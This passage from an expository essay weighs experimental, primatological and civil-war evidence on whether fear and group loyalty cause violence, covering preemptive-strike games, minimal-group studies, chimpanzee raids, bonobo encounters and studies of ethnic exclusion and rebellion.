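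The calculation also shows how expectations can be self-fulfilling. If two risk-neutral players in the 2013 game each think the chance of an attack is below 18 per cent, both hold back and each leaves with 1,500 yen. If each thinks the chance is higher than that, both attack, and they average 950 yen. The difference in expectations is enough to produce these outcomes, even if the second pair is no greedier or more frightened than the first.

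The students in Jing and colleagues' study expected attack rates well above the threshold. The same formula gives thresholds of 25 per cent for the American payoffs, about 20 for the Chinese and 18 for the Japanese, while the average expected attack rates ranged from 34 to 62 per cent. The students gave these estimates after playing, so some may have been excuses for attacking. But if the estimates reflect what they expected while playing, even a calm player would have had enough reason to attack. The game is good evidence that expecting an attack leads people to attack, but it does not show that they need to feel afraid.

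### Whether the emotion adds anything

Nir Halevy, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, tested whether fear causes attack by changing players' emotions but not the payoffs in a game. Each player had $3, and the first to attack kept $2.50 and left the other with $0.50. Chipman reports that 50 per cent of players attacked when Halevy had not induced any particular emotion, compared with 49 per cent of those he had made fearful, 51 per cent of the happy and 31 per cent of the hopeful.

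Hope thus made a large difference, but fear made no visible one. However, Halevy induced these emotions by asking people to recall experiences from their own lives, and someone remembering a frightening night in the mountains is not necessarily afraid of the person at the other computer. Jing and colleagues note that in Halevy's research, a greater perceived risk of being attacked did make people attack more often. His later commentary, *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity* (2023), still includes preemptive strikes among the things fear can prompt.

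The students in the 2017 experiment answered two questions that come close to separating expectation from emotion. Attackers averaged 5.47 on a seven-point scale when asked how concerned they had been that their partner would press faster, while the others averaged 3.72. When asked how anxious they had been about it, attackers averaged 4.62 and the others 3.80. Concern distinguished the attackers better than anxiety did. This is weak evidence, since people who are anxious about something are usually concerned about it too, and the students answered after they had played.

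Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, make a stronger case for emotion. Of their 140 Chinese participants, those who faced an opponent able to attack reported more fear and more hope than those who did not. In their analysis, fear accounted for part of the increase in attacks, and hope had the opposite effect. But they measured fear by asking participants, after the choice, how worried they were that the other person would attack. A participant who calmly expected an attack could report high worry, and so could one who had just attacked and wanted to justify it.

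Their experiment also found more attacks on harmless opponents than the original did. When both players could attack, 56.5 per cent did, but 32.4 per cent attacked even when the opponent had no button, compared with about 4 per cent in 2013. One reason may be that the instructions described the red button as a way to protect one's money, which could have confused players who were in no danger. When Liu and colleagues added a milder blue button, 16.9 per cent of the players who faced a harmless opponent still chose the red one. Spite may be more common than the Japanese experiments suggest, or these players may have misunderstood the game.

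People can also feel afraid without attacking. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes three experiments with groups of Chinese students. In the first, students who faced a threat from the other group felt intense fear and hope, but their attacks did not change. Threat led to more attacks only in the two later experiments, where the researchers added punishment or a leader to make the groups more like real ones.

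Panic does not seem necessary for attack either. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues gave players five minutes to decide, and about 40 per cent of individuals still attacked other individuals. In the 2013 experiments almost everyone who attacked pressed the button within the first second, but the rules rewarded speed, and a player who had decided in advance would press just as fast as one who panicked.

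Haste may still make people more hostile in other situations. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2026), 1,120 British adults played a game in which two people competed for a prize and each chose to act aggressively or peacefully. Players who had only ten seconds to choose were aggressive more often than players with no time limit. Those who had to wait a minute and write down their reasons were aggressive less often, and their choices fitted their beliefs about other people better. But a player who expects an aggressive opponent in this game does best by acting peacefully, so the extra aggression under time pressure was not preemptive self-defence. The experimenters also varied how much time players had, not how afraid they were.

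### From lost yen to killing

The stakes in these experiments were small. A student could lose 1,000 yen, but no one risked injury, saw a victim's face or had to live with having killed someone. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi point out that their participants came from a rich, educated society with strong norms against aggression. According to Chipman, Halevy thinks his findings apply better to everyday relationships than to governments and armies, where procedures may outweigh a passing emotion.

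The rules also make attacking unusually attractive. Pressing the button always disarms the opponent, whereas a man who is punched can punch back and a murdered man's friends may retaliate. In most versions, players could not talk to their opponent, leave or call the police, and they had no harmless way to defend themselves when they first chose. When Kashihara and Shimizu gave players a defence and removed the advantage of pressing first, attacks were uncommon. Experiments in which players cannot leave may tell us more about two gang members who cannot leave their street than about most people who feel threatened.

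Higher stakes do not necessarily make people readier to attack, because the consequences of attacking get worse as well. Consider a drug dealer who thinks a rival may shoot him, and suppose that shooting first would end the danger. If he thinks being shot is a hundred times as bad as the consequences of shooting first, then under the formula he should shoot when the chance of an attack is above about 2 per cent. If the prospect of prison and guilt makes shooting half as bad as being shot, the threshold rises to about 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, and few people decide whether to kill by working out an average. Still, courts that rarely convict might make a place more murderous in this way, without making anyone more fearful by nature. The dealer would fire on less evidence against his rival, and the rival, knowing this, would have more reason to fire first.

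## Group loyalty and hostility to outsiders

If a drug dealer is threatened and a friend joins the fight, the friend may do so because he cares about the dealer, because he hates the other gang, or for both reasons. According to *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, taking part in many conflicts between groups helps one's own side and hurts the other at the same time, so an observer cannot tell these motives apart.

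Tribalism includes both in-group favouritism (giving more help or trust to members of one's own group) and out-group hostility (a willingness to harm people because they belong to another group). The claim that removing fear and tribalism would end most violence treats the two as a single drive. A woman who coaches her own village's football team every Saturday, and never the next village's, favours her village without wishing the neighbours harm. If most people are like her, evidence that people favour their own group is not by itself evidence that they want to hurt anyone else.

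### Minimal groups

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), the psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group. They assigned schoolboys in Bristol to two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group, and could give nothing to himself. The boys still gave more to members of their own group.

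Tajfel also offered choices in which a boy could not both get the most points for his own side and beat the other side. For example, a boy might have to choose between 19 points for an insider and 25 for an outsider, 7 for the insider and 1 for the outsider, or something in between. A boy who wanted only to help his own side would choose 19 and 25. The boys tended to accept fewer points for their own side to keep it ahead. This looks a little like hostility, though it is also close to the relative sense of fairness that von Hippel lists as a separate obstacle to peace. The boys also could not take points away from anyone, so the most hostile choice available was to give an outsider only a few.

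In the meta-analysis *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation* (2014), Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 effect sizes from later experiments. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person playing with an insider will be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person playing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. The gap was larger in games where the players' winnings depended on each other's choices (0.42) than in games where one person simply gave money away (0.19), so part of the favouritism may come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return.

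A gap like this could come from favouring insiders or from penalising outsiders. Suppose people give an average of 50 yen to a stranger they know nothing about. Giving 60 to insiders and 50 to outsiders would favour insiders, while giving 50 to insiders and 40 to outsiders would penalise outsiders. Balliet and colleagues found extra help for insiders and no penalty for outsiders. Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, also conclude from this literature that people treat a known outsider much as they treat a stranger whose group they do not know.

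Favouritism can still do a lot of damage. A landlord who lets his flats only to people from his home town may leave other families homeless. But he does not intend their hardship, and his choice would not be violence in the narrow sense even if somebody died of cold.

### The harm-option game

Experiments on sharing money can reveal little about hostility, because the meanest choice is to give nothing. In an older game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, players can also harm the other group. Each member of two groups decides whether to keep some money or contribute it to their group's effort, which benefits their own group and hurts the other (Weisel and Böhm, 2015, *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*). Each person does best by keeping the money, each group does best if all its members contribute, and the two groups together do best if nobody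 does. People still contribute a good deal, but their reasons remain unclear because every contribution both helps their own group and hurts the other.

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) separated the package in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*. They put players into two groups of three, gave each player some tokens and added a second pool, which helped a player's own group without touching the other. One token had these effects, in units of money:

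| Use of one token | The player | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to the pool that only helps | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Give it to the pool that also harms | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A selfish player keeps every token, while a loyal player gives tokens away because each one costs the giver 1 unit and earns the two teammates 2 units in total. A player who gives can also harm the other group at no extra cost. Anyone with even a slight wish to hurt outsiders should therefore choose the pool that harms them, and so should anyone who mainly wants to earn more than they do.

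In an experiment by Halevy and colleagues, players gave almost exclusively to a pool that helped their own group, rather than to one that also harmed the opposing group. When teammates could talk before playing, they gave more to each other but did no more harm to their opponents.

This is good evidence that loyalty does not normally bring hatred with it, but it does not rule out loyalty as a cause of violence. In the older game, people paid to damage the other group when that was the only way to help their own, and war is more like that game. A man who enlists because his brothers have, and who bears the enemy no ill will, still shoots at them. Removing hatred from human nature would not stop him, but giving him a harmless way to protect his brothers might, and that would not require changing his nature.

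### When people do harm outsiders

Weisel and Böhm ran the harm-option game with football fans and supporters of political parties, who have real rivalries. Even they were mostly reluctant to do active harm. Stronger enmity made them withhold help from the other side, but it did not make them pay to hurt it. The exception was an out-group that participants objected to on moral grounds. *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation* describes a later version in which three people with similar politics faced three supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party in Germany, because earlier work had shown that political rivalry produces harm as well as loyalty.

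The options a game allows also affect how willing people are to harm outsiders. In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, people were less inclined to harm the other group when they could also help it. Perhaps some players in harm-only games choose harm less out of hostility than because they want to interact with the other group and have no other way to do so.

Acting as a group also seems to make people more competitive. In *The Tribal Instinct Hypothesis*, Van Vugt and Park review experiments in which people who tend to cooperate as individuals tend to compete when they play the same game in groups against other groups. Van Vugt and Park attribute this largely to fear and distrust, because groups expect each other to cheat. This makes it hard to explain the result by tribalism alone, since the players may be protecting themselves from an expected harm rather than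 acting on dislike.

Nationality can have a similar effect. In the preemptive strike game, players attacked insiders and outsiders from minimal groups at about the same rate, but Chinese and Japanese students attacked some foreigners more often. Imada and Mifune connect that exception with later work by Romano and colleagues, who found that people expect citizens of certain nations to be more aggressive and competitive than they are. If so, some of the harm between nations comes from misjudging the other side, which better information might correct.

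### How war could spread altruism and hostility together

If loyalty and hostility are separate, there must be some reason the same people so often show both. Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members were brave and ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would defeat most other tribes, and that this would be natural selection. He also saw that the bravest members of a tribe are the most likely to die, and so tend to leave fewer children than those who avoid the fighting.

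The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles built a model of this problem in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Each person in it inherits two separate traits. One makes the person either an altruist, who pays a cost to help the group, or a non-altruist. The other makes the person either parochial, which means hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. Someone with both the altruistic and the parochial trait is a parochial altruist. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

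1. Within each group, altruists pay to produce benefits that everyone shares. Non-altruists take their share and pay nothing, so they tend to leave more children.
2. Groups meet. If the meeting is peaceful, tolerant people gain from it, for example through trade, and parochial people miss out. The more parochial people there are, the likelier it is that the meeting turns hostile.
3. A hostile meeting may become a war. Only parochial altruists fight, because fighting means risking one's life for the group and against outsiders. The side with more fighters usually wins.
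4. Many fighters die, but the winning group takes over the losers' territory and fills it with its own children.

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders succeeds without the other. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices to help others but never fight the wars that would let their groups expand at the expense of others, so non-altruists gradually replace them. Parochial non-altruists lose the gains from trade because they are hostile to outsiders, and they win no territory because they will not risk their lives.

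Parochial altruists lose out by helping their group and by fighting outsiders, so they do worse than other members of their own group. War can still make them more common in the population as a whole. In an example with invented numbers, two groups of 100 people fight. The first has 60 parochial altruists and the second has 20, so parochial altruists make up 40 per cent of the whole population. The first group wins but loses 12 of them in the fighting, which leaves 48 among 88 people and lowers their share of the group from 60 per cent to about 55. If the winners' children then replace the losing group entirely, the share in the whole population rises from 40 per cent to about 55.

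Choi and Bowles ran computer simulations under conditions they considered likely for humans during the late Ice Age and just after it. Altruism toward one's own group and hostility to outsiders could not survive separately, but they could spread together by promoting wars. The populations tended to settle into one of two states. In one, parochial altruists, who had both traits, were common and so was war. In the other, most people were tolerant non-altruists who traded peacefully but did little for each other.

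The model shows that loyalty and hostility could have evolved in this way, but not that they did. It works only if wars are frequent and deadly enough to outweigh the losses inside each group, and if groups differ enough in their share of fighters. The advantage would shrink if victors usually absorbed the losers instead of replacing them, or if people often moved between groups. The model offers a reason why selection might have joined altruism and hostility, but it assumes that they are separate traits, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

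### The male warrior hypothesis

Some evolutionary psychologists think war shaped the evolution of men in particular. In *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation* (2024), Belinchón, Polo and colleagues summarise the male warrior hypothesis as the idea that selection favoured men who cooperated with their own group to outcompete rival groups. Van Vugt and Park defend a stronger form, in which men also evolved a readiness to attack other groups because victory could bring territory, status and mates.

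Almost all armies, militias and street gangs consist mainly of men, and most of their victims are men too. Van Vugt and Park also give an estimate that violence between groups killed 20 to 30 per cent of men in ancestral times. McDermott (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on the current wars*, cites studies in which between a third and two-thirds of men died violently in conflict, though she adds that reported rates are far lower in many populations. These estimates vary widely and depend heavily on which societies researchers pick, so they are weak evidence of how strong the resulting natural selection was.

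The fact that men do the fighting also does not show why they do. *Why war is a man's game* presents a mathematical model in which only men may come to take part in war, even if they did not start out bigger or more aggressive than women. In the model, people compete for descendants chiefly with others of their own sex, and that alone can lead to exclusively male warfare. Men's tendency to take part in war would still be an evolved one.

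McDermott argues that human nature does not itself cause war. In her view, evolution gave people the capacity for war, above all the ability to form large coalitions, and particular circumstances trigger it. This is very plausible, but it gives little support to the claim that removing fear and tribalism would end violence. People also need to work in large groups to build a railway, so removing that ability would make an agent peaceful but also unable to do much useful work.

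Yokota and colleagues (2025), in *Do Men Become Warriors?*, carried out the newest direct test of whether men attack outsiders more than women do. They told 70 Japanese students, 36 men and 34 women, that they belonged to one of two groups of four. The other players did not exist. Each student received 300 yen for each of three pools and could keep any of it or pay it in:

- In the cooperation pool, the experimenters doubled the money and shared it among the student's own group.
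- In the exploitation pool, a payment of 100 yen took 100 yen from the other group and gave the student's own group 200.
- In the aggression pool, a payment of 100 yen took 200 yen from the other group and gave nobody anything.

Only the aggression pool isolates pure harm. Averaged over both versions of the experiment, men paid about 89 yen into it and women about 39. The difference was not statistically significant, and telling students that everyone in the session was of their own sex made no difference either. Yokota and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis but warn that the sample was small. An experiment with about 35 people of each sex could easily miss a real sex difference of this size, so the result is closer to inconclusive than to a refutation.

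Nearly half of the students, men and women combined, paid into the aggression pool, spending their own money to hurt strangers for no gain. This is much more harm than Halevy and colleagues saw. One reason may be that harming did not compete with helping, because students had a separate 300 yen for each pool. They may also have felt that they were supposed to use every pool. Expectations probably mattered too, since students who expected more aggression from others paid more for it themselves. The correlation was very strong among men (0.82) and moderate among women (0.49). The influence could run in either direction, because people who have decided to harm others may assume that others will do the same.

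In a 2016 review of research on parochial altruism, Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune raised the broader objection that people in laboratories seldom attack outsiders who pose no threat to them. Imada and Mifune use this finding to criticize a model of war by the anthropologist Luke Glowacki, in which two groups either cooperate or fight. They point out that groups can also leave each other alone, and that people in experiments usually prefer this. A model without this choice will make war look more natural than it is.

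Van Vugt and Park can answer this, because they expect strong hostility only towards groups that resemble rival tribes, such as nations or ethnic groups, and mostly when something signals danger. Admirers of Klee and admirers of Kandinsky are not tribes in this sense, so peace between them would not be surprising. The answer is fair, but its defenders can use it to explain any result unless they say in advance which groups count as tribes and which signals count as danger. It also makes tribalism depend on fear, at least in the sense of expecting harm. If people turn on outsiders mainly when they expect harm from them, then treating fear and tribalism as separate causes, as the removal claim does, counts part of the same cause twice.

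### Chimpanzee raids

Experiments with students cannot show what people's ancestors did to their neighbours, so researchers also look at humanity's closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos.

Chimpanzees live in communities whose members spend the day in small, changing parties. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, most contact with neighbouring communities consists of calling from a distance. But chimpanzees also patrol the edges of their territory, travelling close together in silence, and a meeting can end in a killing. Killing rates vary widely between places. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports 0.8 killings a year for one community in Gabon and 1.38 for the Ngogo community in Uganda, the highest rate of any long-term study. Communities with more males and denser populations tend to kill more.

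Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed at least 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008 and moved into their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* found that Ngogo females then had more infants and more of the infants survived, probably because there was more food and there were fewer hostile neighbours left to kill them. This evidence comes from one community before and after one expansion, but a benefit of this kind would allow selection to favour raiding. The gains in land and surviving infants also make the raids look less like hatred of strangers for its own sake.

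### The Ngogo split

In a later case, in the Ngogo chimpanzee community, the victims knew their attackers. At its peak the community had nearly 200 members in two loose clusters, Western and Central, which groomed and mated with each other and fought outsiders together. On 24 June 2015 some of the Western chimpanzees heard others nearby, probably from the Central cluster. KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026) reports that the primatologist Aaron Sandel saw the Western chimpanzees go quiet and touch each other, apparently for reassurance, as if they had heard outsiders. Then they ran, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. The clusters avoided each other for six weeks.

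By 2018 the chimpanzees had split into two groups. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts the Western group at 83 and the Central group at 107. The Western group then began killing members of the Central group. Between 2018 and 2024 researchers saw or found physical evidence of attacks on seven adult males and 17 infants, and Sandel told Live Science that there had been more in 2025 and 2026. The first known victim was an adolescent male called Errol, whom Sandel had watched grow up. Although the Western group did the attacking, it had only 10 mature males in 2018, compared with about 30 in the Central group, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*.

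In *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the killings they describe challenge the idea that ethnic, religious and other cultural markers are the main drivers of human war. Chimpanzees have no religion or ideology, and these had lived in one community for years, yet they killed former companions after it split. On this account, broken relationships come first and cultural markers may be secondary.

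Nobody knows why the relationships broke down. Live Science lists several possible causes: the community's unusual size, competition for food and mates, the deaths of five adult males and one adult female in 2014, a new alpha male in 2015, and an epidemic that killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. The epidemic came after the first break, so at most it made matters worse. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, the primatologist Miquel Llorente objects that these causes are inferred from correlations, and that the community may simply have grown too large to feed itself. Ana María Fidalgo de las Heras, who heads the Spanish Primatology Association, adds that the study says much less about females than about males. Both doubt easy comparisons with human violence, and Sandel himself cautions against the label "civil war".

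The one earlier case to compare is a chimpanzee community at Gombe in Tanzania that split in the 1970s. Over four years, the males of one faction killed an adult female and all six males of the other. Some critics thought the violence might be explained by researchers feeding the Gombe chimpanzees. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so that explanation does not apply there.

The split among the Ngogo chimpanzees complicates the claim that removing fear and tribalism would end most human violence. It confirms that apes can treat old companions as enemies once they belong to another group, which is a clear example of out-group hostility. But the groups were new, and if competition for food or mates drove them apart, the hostility between them was partly a result of conflict before it became a cause. Chimpanzees with no sense of group membership might still have fought over the same fruit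 trees, though perhaps not in groups.

### Bonobos

Bonobos also live in distinct communities, but members of different communities may groom each other and feed side by side for hours. *Food Sharing across Borders* records the first observation of two communities sharing meat. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* reports that females regularly teamed up with females from the other community to attack males. Coalitions within a community mostly targeted outsiders, but the clashes were small and few individuals joined in.

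*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference between the species in aggression within 22 zoo groups. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Groups of the same species also differed widely, and CNA's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* notes that the most and least aggressive groups were both bonobos. These findings cover only aggression within groups, and zoo animals do not patrol borders. Still, bonobos evidently combine a good deal of aggression and clear group membership with tolerance of outsiders, so neither aggression nor belonging to a group is enough to produce raids.

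Until recently, no bonobo was known to have died from an attack between communities. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the first known case, in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2024. Four females and a male from one community chased and attacked Rose, a female from another, in and below a fruiting tree. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother took the infant, swung her by the arm and dropped her from about three metres. Their mother then carried the infant, and even held her to the nipple, until the infant died the next day.

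Gareta García and colleagues think the infant's death was a by-product of the attack on Rose, since none of the attackers targeted the infant, and the female who took her seems to have tried to adopt her. It is also a single event in decades of observation. Bonobos can gang up on an outsider with fatal results, but nobody has seen them raid their neighbours and kill adults as chimpanzees do.

### What living apes can show about human ancestors

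Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all descend from an earlier ape, and chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to us. McDermott writes that "our chimpanzee ancestors" practised violent conflict more than six million years ago, but that ape was not a chimpanzee, and evidence about its behaviour is indirect.

Humans and chimpanzees both kill members of neighbouring groups, and bonobos generally do not. The usual argument is that their common ancestor probably raided its neighbours, because this requires fewer evolutionary changes. The behaviour would have had to disappear only once, in the line leading to bonobos, rather than appear separately in humans and in chimpanzees. Reasoning about shared traits led many researchers to the same conclusion. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* reports that by the 1980s hunting, tool-making and deadly relations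 between groups all seemed likely to have been inherited from the common ancestor.

A difference of one evolutionary change is weak evidence, however. *Why war is a man's game* lists spotted hyenas, wolves and lions alongside chimpanzees as animals that regularly fight lethal conflicts between groups. Killing neighbours has evidently evolved more than once, so it could have evolved separately in humans. It is also risky to assume that the common ancestor behaved like chimpanzees. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, found that the muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs have not changed in bonobos since they split from chimpanzees, which makes bonobos the better model of the ancestor in that respect. This finding does not show how the ancestor treated its neighbours, but it gives no reason to think that chimpanzees are the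 species that stayed the same.

Chimpanzees and bonobos split only about two million years ago, yet chimpanzees raid neighbouring groups while bonobos share meat with theirs. Whichever behaviour is older, the difference arose within that time. The human line separated from both about eight million years ago, so it has had four times as long to change in either direction.

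## Group identity in civil wars and massacres

Civil wars between 1945 and 1999 killed at least 16.2 million people, about five times as many as wars between states, according to *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003). If group bias causes killing on that scale, countries with many ethnic groups should have more civil wars than countries with only one.

### Ethnic diversity and the outbreak of civil war

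Fearon and Laitin tested this with 127 civil wars in 161 countries. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it was fought between a state and an organised group and killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. Their main measure of diversity was ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two people picked at random from a country belong to different ethnolinguistic groups.

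More diverse countries had more civil wars, as the theory predicts, but the pattern disappeared when Fearon and Laitin compared countries with similar incomes. In their main analysis, which leaves out 13 wars against colonial empires, the coefficient for fractionalisation is 0.166, with a standard error of 0.373. This estimate implies that the yearly odds of a civil war are 18 per cent higher in a country where any two people are certain to belong to different groups than in one where everybody belongs to the same group. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from odds 43 per cent lower to odds about two and a half times as high, so they found no clear effect of diversity, but a fairly large one remains possible.

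Other conditions made a much clearer difference. The table gives the estimated chance that a civil war starts within ten years in an otherwise typical country.

| Condition | Country at the 10th percentile | Country at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 18% | 1% |
| Population | 6.4% | 16.4% |
| Share of land that is mountainous | 6.5% | 13.2% |

Fearon and Laitin think income matters mainly because poor states have weak police and armies. Rebels usually start out few in number, and they survive only if soldiers cannot find them and villagers do not inform on them. Villagers may keep quiet out of ethnic loyalty, or because the rebels can find out and punish anyone who talks to the police. Ethnic rebels often treat their own people with great cruelty to stop them from informing. Fearon and Laitin call their interpretation "more Hobbesian than economic", since a weak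 state gives people more to fear and more opportunity to seize power.

Fearon and Laitin classed 58 of the 114 wars outside the colonial empires as ethnic and another 20 as mixed or ambiguous, judging by whether the fighters mobilised mainly along ethnic lines. They accept that ethnic antagonism often motivates rebels, but argue that it is too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not in another. Ethnic antagonism could therefore be necessary for many wars and still not help to predict them.

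Comparing countries with similar incomes may also hide part of the effect of ethnic divisions, which could lead to war indirectly by keeping a country poor or its government weak. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge this, but reply that the violence would then probably result from the conditions that favour rebels rather than from cultural antagonism.

### Groups shut out of power

Fractionalisation also doesn't measure who governs. A country with two ethnic groups of equal size scores 0.5 whether the groups share power or one runs the government and keeps the other out of the army and the courts.

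For *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Cederman, Wimmer and Min asked nearly 100 experts how much say each politically relevant ethnic group had in its country's executive between 1946 and 2005. The data cover 29,519 group-years (one group in one year) and include 146 cases in which a group became involved in a new armed conflict with the government. A conflict needed only 25 battle deaths in a year to count, and about half reached 1,000.

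| Group's position | Group-years | New conflicts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Facing active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues compare a yearly rebellion rate of 0.66 per cent for all excluded groups (the last four rows) with 0.23 per cent for included ones. But the second figure counts groups that ruled alone or almost alone, which by definition could not rebel against the government. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33 per cent, which makes excluded groups twice as likely to rebel rather than three times. The main statistical analysis leaves out the ruling groups and also adjusts for group size, past conflict,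 national income and population. With those adjustments, the risk for excluded groups is again about three times as high. For groups that had lost power within the previous two years, it was 5.3 times as high as for included groups.

Governments may also exclude groups they already expect to rebel. If a group lost power and began fighting in the same year, the researchers recorded the position it held before the fighting. This avoids counting an exclusion as the cause of the rebellion that provoked it, but it does not help if the government excluded the group years earlier because it expected a rebellion.

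The finding gives some support to the claim that removing fear and tribalism would end most violence, though more because of in-group favouritism than hatred. Cederman and colleagues expect officials to favour their own ethnic group when they hand out jobs and public services, and members of other groups to resent it. Favouritism that would do little harm in a football coach may provoke a war when a minister practises it. If rulers had no such bias, this grievance would not arise. But rebels need not be tribal to feel it, since anyone who cannot get a fair trial because of the language she speaks has reason to be angry, whatever she thinks of her own group.

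Exclusion makes rebellion more likely, but groups facing active discrimination became involved in a new conflict in fewer than one year in a hundred.

### Polarisation

In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) tested whether the danger of conflict comes from a few large groups facing each other rather than from many groups. Polarisation measures how close a country is to being split into two equal blocs.

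If all groups are equally different from one another and group *i* makes up a share *nᵢ* of the population, the two measures are:

- Fractionalisation = the sum over all groups of *nᵢ*(1 − *nᵢ*)
- Polarisation = the sum over all groups of *nᵢ*²(1 − *nᵢ*)

A country with ten groups of 10 per cent each scores 0.9 on fractionalisation but only 0.09 on polarisation. A country with two groups of 50 per cent each scores 0.5 on fractionalisation and 0.25 on polarisation. The polarisation measure squares each group's share to give large groups more weight, on the reasoning that their members have more people to identify with and fight beside.

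Esteban and colleagues derived three measures from a theory of how intense a conflict will be: polarisation, fractionalisation and an index of the average difference between groups. They found that these measures were significantly related to conflict. The relationships remained when they accounted for how cohesive the groups were and the importance of public goods in each country.

Fearon and Laitin had looked for something similar. They marked countries that had an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8 per cent, and found no higher risk of civil war. But this yes-or-no measure puts a country split 90 to 10 in the same category as one split 52 to 48, although their polarisation scores are 0.09 and 0.25. Fearon and Laitin also counted outbreaks of war, while the theory behind the polarisation measure concerns intensity. Civil wars might be no more likely in a divided country, but more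 intense when they happen.

The type of prize may matter too. In a review from the same year, Esteban and colleagues report that polarisation influences conflict more when the prize is "public", meaning that everyone on the winning side can enjoy it, as with political power. This fits well with the finding that groups shut out of the state are the most likely to fight it.

The disagreement over diversity is therefore smaller than it first appears. When Wimmer, Cederman and Min analysed the same power data country by country, they also found that very diverse societies were not more prone to conflict, but states that excluded much of their population on ethnic grounds were. Research on inequality shows a similar contrast. Fearon and Laitin found no clear link between civil war and income inequality among individuals. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) compared ethnic groups instead and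 found that in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the national average.

None of these studies measured what the fighters felt. The studies also left out much of the violence in which tribalism seems most obvious. Cederman and colleagues excluded massacres, genocides and riots, and Fearon and Laitin excluded massacres that met no organised resistance.

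### Arming after a state collapses

In *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (1993), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a security dilemma can lead to ethnic war even without hatred. A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. The idea comes from the study of relations between states, which have no common government to protect them. Posen applied it to ethnic groups whose state has collapsed.

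Suppose the police disappear from a valley with two villages, each home to a different ethnic group. The first village buys 50 rifles to guard its houses. The second cannot tell whether the rifles are for defence, because they could also be used to attack, so it buys 60. The first village takes this as a sign that it was right to worry. If either village expects to be weaker next year, it may decide to attack now.

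This is the preemptive strike game with villages in place of students. Even a calm villager would probably buy a rifle, so the account is a problem for step 3 of the removal claim.

Tribalism still matters here, because Posen's explanation works only if the villagers decide by ethnic group whose rifles protect them and whose threaten them. If they instead trusted the honest families in both villages and distrusted the thieves in both, the police might disappear without setting one village against the other.

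Cederman and colleagues object that a theory that starts from state collapse overlooks how often the state itself helps cause ethnic wars, as in Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Where there is no state, they expect local fighting over land or political control, but not a full civil war.

### Rwanda in 1994

The Rwandan genocide took place in an unusually strong state, with officials reaching down to units of a few hundred households or fewer. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and many had intermarried, although European colonisers had hardened the division between them. Early commentators often attributed the genocide to state collapse or to ancient hatred between the two groups, but later research contradicted both explanations.

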